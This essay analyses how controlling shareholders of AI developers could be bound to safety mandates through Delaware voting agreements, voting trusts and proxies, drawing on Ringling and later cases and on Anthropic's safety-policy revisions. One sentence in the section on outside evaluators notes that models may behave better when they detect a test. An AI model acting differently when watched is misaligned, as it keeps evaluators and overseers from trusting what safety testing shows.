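# Binding the controlling shareholders of AI developers to safety mandates through voting agreements and trusts

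## Who controls AI developers and what shareholder votes decide

A controlling shareholder is a person or group with enough votes to decide the questions a company puts to its shareholders. This usually takes more than half the votes, whatever share of the company's value the holder owns. Several of the American companies that build the most capable AI systems have a controlling shareholder. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta, and Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, control its parent company, Alphabet. Elon Musk controls SpaceX, the rocket company that absorbed his AI developer xAI in February 2026. At Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, seven co-founders share control with a trust. A nonprofit foundation controls OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

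A safety mandate is a written commitment about how an AI developer must handle dangerous systems, framed so that shareholders can advance it by voting. It might require outside testers to examine any model above a stated level of danger before the company releases it. Company law offers several ways to tie a controlling shareholder's votes to such a mandate. The shareholder can sign a voting agreement, promising to vote the shares in a stated way. In a voting trust, the shareholder transfers the shares to a trustee, who votes them. An irrevocable proxy gives someone else the authority to vote the shares, and the owner cannot withdraw it. The company can also sign a contract that limits its own conduct, or issue a special share to a trust. Apart from the company's own contracts, these devices work through votes, so they apply only to the few matters that shareholders vote on.

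### Shares, votes and the charter

A corporation is a legal person separate from its shareholders, who own it. An ordinary share gives its holder a vote and a claim on the company's money, which consists of dividends and a part of whatever remains if the company closes. The company's highest governing document is its charter, called the certificate of incorporation in Delaware, which fixes the rights of each class of shares. The bylaws rank below the charter and mostly deal with procedure. The law of the state where a company incorporates governs relations among its shareholders and directors, wherever its offices are. Most large American companies incorporate in Delaware.

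Under Delaware Code's *Meetings of stockholders*, each share carries one vote unless the charter provides for more or fewer. Founders use that exception to keep control after selling most of the company. They are the usual holders of high-vote stock, which carries more than one vote per share. Suppose a founder owns all the ten-vote shares and everybody else owns one-vote shares. If the founder's shares are a fraction *f* of the total, the founder casts 10*f* votes against 1 − *f* for the others, and has a majority once *f* passes 1/11, or about 9.1% of the shares. If each founder share carries *k* votes, the threshold is 1/(*k* + 1).

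According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1* (2026), the preliminary prospectus for its stock-market listing in June, the company would have, for example, about 7.38 billion Class A shares with one vote each and 5.70 billion Class B shares with ten votes each. Class B would make up 44% of the shares and carry 89% of the votes. Musk, who owns most of Class B, would have 82.4% of the votes.

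Some of those votes come from shares that Musk may never own outright. In January 2026 the board granted him a billion Class B shares that vest only if the company reaches a series of market values and establishes a permanent Mars colony of at least a million people. Another 302 million shares depend on data centres in space. He can vote all of these shares before they vest, and by the prospectus's share counts they carry about a fifth of all votes. He would control SpaceX without them, but the grant shows how widely voting power can be separated from the economic claim that normally comes with it.

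### What shareholders decide and what the board decides

Shareholders' main power is to elect the board of directors. Delaware companies hold an election every year. If a company is 30 days late in holding its scheduled annual meeting, or has set no date and goes 13 months without one, any shareholder or director can ask the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, to order a meeting. Unless the charter or bylaws set another rule, the candidates with the most votes win, even if they receive less than half. Other ordinary questions need a majority of the votes that are present at the meeting and entitled to be cast on the matter. If holders of 70% of the votes attend, a block of just over 35% can decide the question, so a shareholder can control a company with less than half of all votes.

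Shareholders with a majority of the votes can usually also remove a director without giving a reason, though companies whose directors serve staggered terms may require one.

To amend the charter, the board must approve and propose the amendment, and then holders of a majority of all outstanding votes must accept it. Mergers, the sale of substantially all the company's assets and dissolution usually follow the same order. A controlling shareholder can therefore block any of these alone but normally cannot start one without the board. In practice, this limit is weak where the controlling shareholder also picks the board.

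The directors decide almost everything else. Under section 141(a) of Delaware's General Corporation Law, a company's business and affairs are "managed by or under the direction of a board of directors", except where the statute or the charter provides otherwise. The board appoints the chief executive and other officers, who run the company from day to day. Texas and Nevada divide power in the same basic way.

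Under the general rule, an AI developer's board and officers, not its shareholders, decide whether to begin a training run, how long to test a model, when to release it and how much to spend on computing. Anthropic has recently made several decisions of this kind. It gave only a limited group access to Mythos Preview, a model with unusual strength in cybersecurity, and chose not to build image and video generators, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. It has also committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

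Shareholders do not vote on model releases, so a safety mandate can affect a release decision only through who sits on the board and what the charter says. A promise by Musk or Zuckerberg to vote against releasing a dangerous model would have no effect. Either could instead promise to vote only for directors who accept the mandate, and against any amendment or merger that would remove it.

Electing directors gives a controlling shareholder only indirect control. Directors owe their duties to the company and its shareholders as a whole, not to whoever elected them, so a director chosen for caution may still approve a release. The shareholder can replace that director afterward, but by then the model may already be in public use. A charter provision gives firmer control, because section 141(a) lets a charter take a decision away from the board or make it depend on the consent of one class of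 shares. But the provision lasts only while its supporters have enough votes to block an amendment.

### Who holds the votes at the end of 2026

Musk's position in SpaceX has barely changed since the listing. He held 48.4% of the stock on June 30 and has had more than 82% of the votes throughout, according to The Standard's *Musk discloses 484pc stake in SpaceX in regulatory filing* (2026). WDEZ reported from the same filing that the 48.4% includes 1.30 billion restricted shares and 350 million shares that he could acquire through options. Without these, he owns a little over a third of the shares outstanding.

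Anthropic, which listed on November 19, splits control between two holders. The co-founders vote through Founder LLC, whose single share carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists their individual holdings of ordinary stock from the prospectus, which total about 1.70 billion shares. The Tech Portal values the outstanding shares at $1.1 trillion at the $83 offer price, so the co-founders own roughly 13% of the equity, or slightly less because their listed holdings include some options.

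The other holder is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects four of the seven directors through its own special share. It is a purpose trust, so its trustees serve a stated purpose rather than named beneficiaries. Nasdaq, where Anthropic trades, classes the company as a "controlled company" because of the trust's power over the board, not the founders' voting majority, as UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* explained. The trust therefore chooses most of the board, and the founders decide most other shareholder votes.

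OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations (PBCs), for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of the people the company affects and a stated public benefit. The OpenAI Foundation kept control of OpenAI's operating company when it became a PBC in October 2025 and held stock in it then worth about $130 billion, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety.

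The entries for Meta and Alphabet in the table below are rounded and describe 2025. Both companies publish the exact figures each year in a proxy statement, the document shareholders receive before the annual meeting.

| Developer | Who controls it | Share of votes | Share of equity | State of incorporation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | More than half (2025) | Under 15% (2025) | Delaware (2025) |
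| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin | More than half together (2025) | Under 15% together (2025) | Delaware (2025) |
| SpaceX, with xAI | Elon Musk | 82.4% after the June listing | 48.4%, counting options and unvested shares | Texas |
| Anthropic | Seven co-founders, through Founder LLC | 50.1% on general matters | About 13% | Delaware |
| Anthropic | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of seven directors | One special share | Delaware |
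| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation | Control, with no percentage stated | Stock worth about $130 billion in October 2025 | Delaware |

The number of people who control the votes in each row matters for any attempt to bind them. At SpaceX, one signature would cover a majority of the votes. At Anthropic, the seven founders decide by majority among themselves, so any four can direct the 50.1%, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* pointed out. An agreement with only three founders would leave the other four free to outvote them.

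### Freedom from investors, and no duty to stay cautious

The problem has two parts. A controlling shareholder can resist investors who want less caution, but nothing obliges that shareholder to stay cautious.

In a company with scattered owners, investors who think a six-month delay wastes money can nominate rival directors or support a takeover, but neither works against a holder with most of the votes. Anthropic warned buyers of its stock that its governance could produce decisions at odds with their financial interests, The Straits Times reported, and Protos quoted its warning that they cannot change the outcome of a vote "regardless of how they vote". This protection may well matter, because a company in Anthropic's financial position has strong reasons to release products quickly. Anthropic recorded an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tech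 Portal, and $69.8 billion of its purchase and lease commitments fall due within twelve months.

The same power also works against investors who want more caution. Meta resisted shareholders who raised children's safety at its annual meetings for years, and in August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns on that subject, The Straits Times reported. The Council of Institutional Investors objected in a letter that buyers of SpaceX's Class A stock would have little or no voice (CII, 2026). They will struggle even to put a question on the ballot, because SpaceX adopted a Texas rule under which most shareholder proposals need a sponsor who has held $1 million of stock or 3% of the voting shares for at least six months. The sponsor must also solicit the holders of at least 67% of the votes. Shareholders other than Musk together hold less than 18%, so no sponsor can meet this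 condition without soliciting Musk.

A controlling shareholder who acts cautiously today does so by choice, and shareholders may ordinarily vote in their own interest. On the day Anthropic listed, its chief executive Dario Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems are safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he wrote, in a message quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He may well keep this promise, but it does not commit Founder LLC to vote in any particular way or bind the other six founders. The seven had stock worth around $141 billion at the offer price, and they have pledged 80% of their personal equity to charity. The pledge weakens their personal motive to put profit first but does not restrict how they vote.

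xAI's history shows how little a charter commitment is worth when the controlling shareholder no longer wants it. The company incorporated in Nevada in March 2023 and became a benefit corporation, that state's relative of the PBC, a month later. Its stated purpose was a material positive impact on society and the environment. In May 2024 it amended its charter again and dropped the status. According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI made the change quietly and still described itself in court as a benefit corporation a year later. The purpose was too broad to count as a safety mandate, so the episode is not evidence that xAI handled its models less carefully afterwards. It does show that writing a commitment into the charter is not enough if the same votes can take it out.

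A binding promise could also cut Musk's voting power. Under SpaceX's charter, a Class B share generally converts to a one-vote Class A share when its owner enters a binding agreement about who controls its vote, with some exceptions. If an agreement on a safety mandate triggered that clause for all the Class B shares he held at the listing, his share of the votes would fall from 82.4% to about 35%, and the right to elect 51% of the directors would pass to the remaining Class B holders.

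## Voting agreements between shareholders

A voting agreement is the simplest way to commit a controlling shareholder's votes, because the shareholder keeps both the shares and the right to vote them. Delaware's Supreme Court upheld such an agreement in 1947, but gave the winning party less than the agreement had promised her.

Suppose an AI developer is a Delaware public benefit corporation with nine directors and 100 million shares with one vote each. The founder owns 60 million shares, outside investors own 39,999,999, and a charitable foundation that works on AI safety owns the remaining share. The founder has said the company will never release a dangerous model without outside testing, and the foundation wants a promise it can enforce in court.

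### What section 218 requires

Under section 218(c) of the Delaware Code, a voting agreement "between 2 or more stockholders" must be in writing and signed by the parties. It may cover "any voting rights", including those used in elections, charter amendments, mergers and written consents, which let shareholders act without a meeting. If an agreement mentioned only meetings, a founder with 60% of the votes could take the same actions by written consent, unless the charter prohibits it.

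The parties can write a specific voting instruction into the agreement, such as to vote against any amendment that deletes the public-benefit purpose. They can promise to vote as they later agree, but this does not settle how they must vote if they disagree. They can also adopt a procedure for deciding how to vote, such as referring the question to a named arbitrator. One contract can combine all three.

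The subsection sets no maximum term for voting agreements and does not require shareholders to file them. Shareholders who set up a voting trust must give the company a copy, which any other shareholder may inspect, but section 218 lets a voting agreement stay private. A foundation that wants public opinion on its side should reserve the right to publish the agreement.

Section 218(d) provides that section 218 does not invalidate other agreements among shareholders, or irrevocable proxies, that are not otherwise illegal. If the founder and the foundation settled their terms in an exchange of unsigned letters, section 218 would not void the deal. But they would lose the express permission in section 218(c) and would have to rely on general contract law to persuade a court to enforce the deal.

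### Why the founder needs a second shareholder

A founder who owns 60% of the votes can win without anyone's help, but a voting agreement requires a second shareholder. A public pledge by the founder alone is not such an agreement, and the founder can withdraw it at any time.

A contract with a foundation that owned no stock would fall outside section 218(c), because the foundation would not be a stockholder. Section 218(d) would not clearly help either, because apart from proxies it mentions only agreements "among stockholders". Such a contract may well be valid, but the founder's lawyers could argue that it is not. Giving the foundation one share would remove that argument, since the statute sets no minimum holding.

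A contract also requires each side to give something. In the 1947 case the court found that the parties' promises to each other were enough, so the foundation can promise to vote its own share as the agreement requires. That vote is worth almost nothing beside 60 million others, but courts do not generally ask whether a bargain was equal. A cautious drafter might add a further promise, such as giving the founder the first chance to buy the share if the foundation sells it.

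The share also brings a right to information. Under section 220, any shareholder with a proper purpose can inspect certain company records, including board minutes, materials provided to directors and directors' independence questionnaires. If the company refuses or does not reply within five business days, the shareholder can go to the Court of Chancery. The purpose must relate to the holder's interest as a shareholder, so a foundation worried about a model would have to connect its request to a coming vote or to the directors' conduct. It would normally see safety test results only if they had gone to the board.

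### Ringling v. Ringling

The leading case on voting agreements is the Delaware Supreme Court's decision in *Ringling Bros.-Barnum & Bailey Combined Shows Inc. v. Ringling* (Pearson, 1947). According to the opinion, the circus company had three shareholders in 1946. Edith Conway Ringling and Aubrey Ringling Haley each owned 315 of its 1,000 shares, and John Ringling North owned the other 370.

The company elected seven directors by cumulative voting, which gives each share as many votes as there are seats and lets its holder concentrate them on a few candidates. Each woman had 2,205 votes and North had 2,590. Alone, each woman could be sure of two seats. Together they could be sure of a fifth, because their 4,410 votes were enough to give five candidates 882 each, and North could give that many to only two.

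In 1941 the women had signed a ten-year agreement to consult each other before every vote and to act jointly. If they could not agree, Karl Loos, a Washington lawyer who had advised both since 1937, would decide. He was to seek good management and as much participation by each family member as that person's ability warranted. From 1943 to 1945 the women agreed on their votes through discussion and elected five directors each year.

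In 1946 Mrs. Ringling and Mrs. Haley agreed on four candidates (themselves, Mrs. Ringling's son Robert and Mrs. Haley's husband James) but not on a fifth. Mr. Haley, who held his wife's proxy, said he would propose a 60-day adjournment but changed his mind on the morning of the meeting. At Mrs. Ringling's request, Loos directed both women to vote for the adjournment. Mr. Haley and North voted against it, and the meeting went on to the election. Loos then told the women to split their votes so that a sitting director, William Dunn, would receive 882 votes. Mr. Haley ignored him and divided all his wife's votes between her and himself.

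| Candidate | Votes if both women had obeyed Loos | Votes as cast | Votes the Supreme Court counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edith Ringling | 882 | 882 | 882 |
| Robert Ringling | 882 | 882 | 882 |
| William Dunn | 882 | 441 | 441 |
| Aubrey Haley | 882 | 1,103 | 0 |
| James Haley | 882 | 1,102 | 0 |
| Mr. Woods (North's candidate) | 864 | 864 | 864 |
| Mr. Griffin (North's candidate) | 863 | 863 | 863 |
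| John Ringling North | 863 | 863 | 863 |

On the votes as cast, Dunn came last of the eight and North's side took three seats instead of two. Mrs. Ringling sued.

Edith Ringling won in the Delaware Court of Chancery in *Ringling v. Ringling Bros.—Barnum & Bailey Combined Shows, Inc.* (1946). Vice-Chancellor Seitz applied Delaware law, although she and Aubrey Haley had signed the agreement in Illinois, because it dealt with votes in a Delaware company. The Haleys argued that the agreement was a voting trust and was void because it did not follow the statute. Seitz disagreed, since the women always cast their own votes and Loos, the arbitrator, had a say only when they were deadlocked. He also rejected the objection that they had merely agreed to agree, because the contract provided for arbitration if they could not.

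Seitz held that when one party defied Loos, the contract made the other party her agent, with an irrevocable proxy to cast the disputed votes. He ordered a new election before a court official, who would have to give effect to the agreement.

The Supreme Court agreed that the contract was valid and that Mrs. Haley had broken it. Pearson wrote that shareholders may bind each other to vote together and that the voting trust statute does not deal with such promises. But he found no proxy, because the contract did not give either woman power to vote the other's shares and each had always voted her own. The court refused to count Mrs. Haley's votes but let the election stand, because North was not a party to the contract and had done nothing wrong.

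That left six directors, three from Mrs. Ringling's list and three from North's, with one seat empty. The adjournment also failed, by North's 370 shares to Mrs. Ringling's 315. Although Mrs. Ringling had proved her case, she did not get the five-seat majority the agreement was meant to produce.

Section 218(c) now expressly permits such agreements, but the dispute over remedies shows why drafters should not rely on a judge to supply a missing term. The founder and the foundation should specify the remedy for a breach, either by granting an express irrevocable proxy or by agreeing that a court may order the founder to vote as promised.

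Pearson also pointed out that nobody could have enforced Loos's decision if both women had preferred to ignore it. The founder and the foundation could likewise agree to ignore their safety mandate, so the agreement constrains the founder very little if the founder appoints the foundation's trustees. Including a second safety organisation, with its own share and right to enforce the agreement, would make it harder for them to waive the mandate quietly.

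### Turning a mandate into votes

Shareholders do not vote on releases, so the drafter has to turn the founder's pledge about outside testing into promises about matters they do vote on. The founder can promise to elect some directors whom the foundation trusts, and to vote against removing the public-benefit purpose, which gives directors a legal reason to put safety ahead of revenue. The founder can also promise to oppose any merger unless the buyer adopts the pledge, because a merger could put the models under an owner who never made it.

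A short agreement along these lines might read:

> 1. The Founder will attend every stockholder meeting, in person or by proxy, and will vote all shares the Founder then holds, at meetings and by written consent:
>
> (a) for the Foundation's nominees as Safety Directors, until they fill at least one third of the board;
>
> (b) against any charter amendment that removes or weakens the public-benefit purpose;
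>
> (c) against any merger, or sale of the business, unless the buyer and its ultimate parent have signed the Mandate;
>
> (d) to remove, within 60 days of a Breach Finding, every director who approved the breach.
>
> 2. "Mandate" means the text in Schedule A. A later text replaces it only if the Foundation agrees in writing.
>
> 3. If the parties disagree about clause 1, the Arbitrator will decide and both will vote as the Arbitrator directs. The Founder will vote to adjourn any meeting that would otherwise take place before the Arbitrator decides.
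>
> 4. The Foundation will vote its share in the same way.

Most of this wording is meant to close a specific loophole. Clause 1 covers shares the founder "then holds" because a promise about today's shares would not clearly cover stock the founder buys later. Clause 1(a) uses a fraction because a promise of three seats would mean little if the board grew to fifteen. Clause 1(c) names the ultimate parent because a buyer could otherwise have a shell subsidiary sign the mandate.

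Some gaps need a change to the company's rules. If a safety director resigns, section 223 normally lets the remaining directors choose the replacement without a shareholder vote. The founder should therefore also promise to support a bylaw that reserves those seats for the foundation's nominees. Clause 1(d) works only if someone can put a removal to a vote. The board can call a special meeting, but shareholders can do so only if the charter or bylaws allow it. If they don't, and the charter also bars written consents, the founder may have to wait for the annual meeting.

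The agreement also has to define a safety director. A drafter could borrow the definition of outside reviewers in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the company's published framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. Reviewers need expertise in testing for dangerous capabilities. Neither they nor their organisation may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they may not have close personal relationships with anyone there.

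The agreement governs only the votes the founder casts as a shareholder. It does not stop a safety director, or a founder who sits on the board, from approving a release.

### Who decides that a breach has happened

Clauses 1(a) to 1(c) apply at every relevant vote. Clause 1(d) applies only after a breach of the mandate, so the agreement must specify how a breach is established. It could use a fixed rule, an outside evaluator's finding or the arbitrator's judgment. A founder who is also chief executive might have to vote for their own removal under clause 1(d), and so would have a strong reason to look for weaknesses in the chosen method.

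A fixed rule makes the duty depend on a fact, such as the release of a model without a published outside test. It is easy to apply, and hard to dispute when outsiders can see the fact. Rules about what a model can do are much weaker. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required full testing of a new model once it had four times the "effective compute" of the last fully tested model, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in method. Anthropic calculated the figure itself and said that it might replace the measure. Its chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy then decided whether the model had reached a danger threshold.

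When Anthropic (2026) replaced the policy, it wrote that these thresholds had turned out to be "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory studies took so long that stronger models were available before the studies finished.

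Crossing a threshold could also have forced Anthropic to adopt costly safeguards or pause, which gave it an incentive not to declare that it had crossed one. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, lists this incentive among the reasons for the rewrite. The incentive would be even stronger if directors also lost their seats after such a declaration. A company could also avoid crossing a threshold by splitting one large training run into several smaller ones, or by stopping just short.

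An outside evaluator can judge technical questions that no rule anticipates, and the founder cannot prevent a finding of breach by declining to make one. But the founder can still influence who the evaluator is and what the evaluator sees. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy required outside review only when a report both covered a "highly capable" model and omitted information important for judging the risk, and Anthropic decided which models were highly capable. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request reviews and approve the reviewers. The foundation should have the same powers, and the agreement should treat a refusal of access or a missed deadline as a finding of breach.

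An evaluator's answer can also be unclear. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, questioned the method of one Anthropic risk report but affirmed that the risk was low, according to a heading in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. A founder would read that as a pass, while a foundation might read it as a failure. The agreement should require the evaluator to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether the company tested the model as the mandate requires. Even an honest answer may be wrong if the model behaves better when it detects a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limit of its risk assessment the possibility that models detect tests more often than the company believes.

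An arbitrator can decide disputes that neither a rule nor a technical finding covers, and Ringling gives this method the firmest legal support. Seitz reasoned that no agreement could provide guidance for every possible vote, and he accepted the single sentence about good management and family participation as a sufficient standard. A court would probably also accept a mandate with a page of principles.

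The obvious way to game arbitration is to choose a friend as arbitrator. Loos had been a lawyer for both women, and the Haleys attacked his impartiality, though Seitz found no support for the charge. The Ringling talks ran until almost midnight before the meeting, so Loos had to rule on the spot. A founder could raise a dispute just as late, withhold relevant documents, or refuse to agree on a successor if the arbitrator resigned. The agreement should name a body to fill the vacancy and let the arbitrator rule against a party who withholds evidence.

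Fixed rules therefore suit events that outsiders can see, and an evaluator suits questions about what a model can do or how well it has been tested. The arbitrator is best kept for disputes about what the agreement means.

### A mandate that refers to the company's own policy

The founder and the foundation take a risk if they skip Schedule A and refer to the company's published safety policy, because the company can rewrite that policy, as Anthropic did with its own in February 2026. The advantages of using the policy are that it already exists, experts wrote it, and it will keep up with the technology.

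A founder might have promised to vote out any director who approved training in breach of "the company's Responsible Scaling Policy". Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic had committed to "pause training" if a model in training matched one that already needed stronger security, until that security was in place. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic instead promised to delay a highly capable model if it had a clear lead over every competitor, or if there was strong evidence that all competitors with such models had risk under control.

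The founder's promise would have lost most of its force that day without a shareholder vote. Both versions of the policy let the board change it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, without needing the Trust's consent. In the example, the founder can choose six of the nine directors, and those six could make the promise meaningless by changing the policy, without the founder breaking it.

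Copying version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy into the contract would have preserved the words "pause training", but a footnote weakened them. It allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, the same threshold without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund concluded that all of the old commitments had been conditional in principle. A founder who wanted to continue training would have cited that footnote, and a rival's conduct might have met its condition.

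A mandate that copies a fixed version of the policy also goes out of date quickly. Anthropic issued eight versions of the policy between September 2023 and May 2026, four of them within about three months in 2026. On February 10, 2026, it determined that its newest model could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, one of the policy's thresholds, but added that ruling this out was becoming difficult. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced that threshold with a higher one, a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. The timing does not prove a motive, but it shows why a copied mandate needs the definitions as well as the commitments, since a company can leave a promise in place and change when it applies.

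Anthropic had a serious argument for the change. If one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to accept much of this reasoning, and they welcomed the regular risk reports that came with it. Anthropic has since used its discretion with some caution. In November 2026, although no incident had forced it to, the company postponed the start of training on its next model by at least six weeks to strengthen security and safeguards (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*).

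Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that a board member described the new approach as more flexible than "tying [ourselves] to the mast". A voting agreement is meant to bind the founder in that way, so the parties need to decide before they sign whether a competitor's recklessness will excuse the founder from complying. If it will, the evaluator or arbitrator should decide when the excuse applies, rather than the founder.

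Under clause 2 of the model agreement, the mandate stays the same when the company rewrites its policy, unless the foundation accepts the new text. Given a rewrite like version 3.0, the foundation could give up the pause commitment in exchange for the risk reports, demand more, or refuse. The company didn't sign the agreement, so it could operate under its new policy in the meantime, but its directors would know how the founder had to vote.

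The parties could go further and treat the deletion of a listed commitment as a breach in itself. This rule would be easy to apply because Anthropic publishes each version of its safety policy with a record of changes. A board could try to avoid the rule by moving commitments into a separate document that it revises more freely. Anthropic's safety roadmap, which version 3.0 introduced, contains public goals rather than hard commitments. Schedule A should therefore list each commitment in full, wherever the company publishes it.

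### The clause in two contested votes

Suppose the example company's charter gives its purpose as developing advanced AI "safely, for the benefit of humanity". The board proposes an amendment to delete "safely". The founder says this makes the sentence tidier, but the foundation says it counts as a weakening under clause 1(b). The arbitrator agrees with the foundation and directs both to vote against the amendment. The founder votes for it anyway, along with investors who hold 25 million shares.

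The amendment needs more than 50 million votes and receives 85 million. The foundation sues, and the court follows Ringling and refuses to count the founder's 60 million, which leaves 25 million, so the amendment fails. The foundation gets the result it was promised in the agreement without a proxy or an order forcing the founder to vote. A merger under clause 1(c) would fail by the same arithmetic.

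This assumes that the court would count the founder's shares in the total when it calculates the majority. It probably would, because the shares are still outstanding. If the court left them out, 25 million votes out of 40 million would carry the amendment. The point did not arise in Ringling, because candidates for director need only more votes than their rivals.

The outcome is very different at the annual election, where the foundation nominates three safety directors under clause 1(a). The founder fears that they will slow the next release and casts 60 million votes for nine other people. The investors have nine candidates of their own. If the court again disregards the founder's votes, it will probably do so for all nine seats, just as the Supreme Court rejected all of Mrs. Haley's votes even though some had gone to two of the three candidates she was required to support. The investors'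 nominees then beat the foundation's by 39,999,999 votes to one.

The prospect of losing the whole board deters the founder, but the foundation gains no seats and may have handed the company to investors who want faster releases. The foundation might therefore prefer not to sue, and the founder may guess this. A promise to vote for somebody therefore needs a stronger remedy than a promise to vote against something. Either a court must order the founder to vote as agreed, or another person must hold a proxy for the 60 million shares.

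The founder could also stay away from the meeting. Pearson noted that owning shares creates no legal duty to vote, and Delaware's default rule requires a majority of the shares to be present. The other shareholders hold only 40%, so they could not hold an election without the founder, and the sitting directors would remain. Clause 1 makes that absence a breach. The foundation could then use its single share to ask the Court of Chancery to order a meeting, where the election would be valid however few shareholders attended. But without the founder's votes, the investors would again outvote the foundation.

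## Voting trusts and irrevocable proxies

The foundation in the example can stop a charter amendment by suing, but it cannot seat its three safety directors unless someone casts the founder's 60 million votes for them. A voting trust or an irrevocable proxy gives another person the power to cast those votes before any dispute starts. A safety organisation with no money in the company can serve as a voting trustee but probably cannot hold an irrevocable proxy, because Delaware requires the proxy holder to have an interest of its own to protect.

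### How a voting trust works

Section 218(a) of the Delaware Code lets a single shareholder create a voting trust, so the founder can set one up with the foundation even if the foundation owns no shares. The founder and the trustee sign a written agreement that sets out how the trustee will vote and for how long. The trustee can be any person, or any organisation with authority to act as a trustee. A foundation without that authority would have to name individuals as trustees instead.

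The founder then transfers the 60 million shares to the trustee and delivers the required copy of the agreement to the company's registered office in Delaware or its principal place of business, where the trust's beneficiaries and the company's shareholders can inspect it. The company cancels the founder's share certificates and issues new ones in the trustee's name. The new certificates and the company's stock ledger must mention the agreement.

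The arrangement binds the founder largely because of the ledger entry. Under section 219, the ledger is the only evidence of who may vote at a meeting. If the founder tries to vote for a rival slate of directors, the company will find no shares in the founder's name to count.

In return, the founder usually receives voting trust certificates. Section 218 does not mention these certificates, so the agreement must set their terms. *Grynberg v. Burke*, a 1979 Chancery ruling, describes a typical set. The holders received all the dividends and would get their shares back when the trust ended, but they could not vote. The founder also keeps a shareholder's right to inspect company records under section 220.

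At the next annual election, the trustee casts 60 million votes for the foundation's three nominees and for six other candidates, so the foundation does not have to sue anyone.

The founder can keep some influence because Section 218(a) leaves the trust's terms to the agreement. The agreement could require the trustee to follow the founder's instructions on everything except safety directors, the public-benefit purpose and mergers. But it should not let the founder take the shares back at will, since the founder could then end the trust just before a vote.

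Under section 218(b), the parties can amend the agreement in writing if they deliver a copy to the company. A founder and a friendly trustee could therefore weaken the terms, though not in secret. The agreement should require the foundation's consent to any change.

### The trustee's duties and liability

The Delaware Code sets few rules for how a trustee must vote, so the agreement has to define the trustee's duties. The Code frees trustees from responsibility "except for their own individual malfeasance", meaning wrongdoing. A trustee who honestly misjudges a candidate is therefore unlikely to owe anyone damages. This protection should make it easier to recruit scientists as trustees, since they might otherwise fear being sued by investors.

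The voting trust agreement should say that the trustee holds the votes to carry out the safety mandate and may use them against the founder's financial interest. In an ordinary voting trust, the person who deposits the shares is also the beneficiary, and a trustee normally serves the beneficiary. Without such a clause, the founder could complain that the trustee was disloyal if it voted against a merger with a buyer who offered twice the market price but refused to sign the mandate.

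Unless the agreement sets another rule, a majority of the trustees decides how to vote all the shares, and a tie divides the votes equally among them. Suppose there are two trustees and the board again proposes to delete "safely" from the charter. If one trustee approves and the other objects, the first casts 30 million votes for the amendment. The investors' 39,999,999 votes bring the total to almost 70 million, and the amendment passes. Having three trustees would avoid most ties.

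A founder might also try to revoke the trust. Jack Grynberg and his family, who had put their shares in Oceanic Exploration into a voting trust, argued that they could end it at any time because they had created it and were its only beneficiaries. Brown refused to accept this without a trial, since other people might have relied on the family's statements about how long the trust would last. The founder in the example is in the same position as the Grynbergs, so the foundation should sign the agreement, give something in return, and have the document record that it is relying on the stated term.

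The trustees can also be a weak point. The Grynbergs' first agreement let a majority of the trustees end the trust at any time. If a safety trust with three trustees had that clause, the founder could end the trust by winning over two of them.

### When a court treats another arrangement as a voting trust

Some shareholders want the effect of a voting trust without the publicity. Six shareholders of American Independent Oil Company tried this in 1950. Together they held about 54.5% of the stock, and they said they wanted to keep the largest shareholder, Phillips Petroleum, from taking control.

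In *Abercrombie v. Davies* (Southerland, 1957), six shareholders signed their share certificates over in blank, placed them in escrow and gave eight "Agents" irrevocable proxies for ten years. Any seven agents could decide how to vote all the shares, and if seven could not agree, an arbitrator would decide. The shareholders did not transfer the shares on the company's books or file the agreement at its Delaware office, both of which the law required for a voting trust.

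The coalition held until December 1954, when the two directors from one member, Ashland Oil, voted with the other side at a board meeting. Phillips and two other shareholders then asked the Court of Chancery to strike down the agreement. The court upheld the parts about shareholder votes as an ordinary agreement like the one in Ringling, but Delaware's Supreme Court reversed.

Chief Justice Southerland found that the six had kept ownership of their shares but had irrevocably given all their votes to a group of fiduciaries, for a fixed period, in order to control the company. That was a voting trust, regardless of what they called it. In Ringling the two women had always cast their own votes, but here seven agents could vote a member's shares against its wishes. Each corporate member could dismiss its own agents, but that made no difference. Because the six had not followed the voting trust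 statute, their whole agreement was void.

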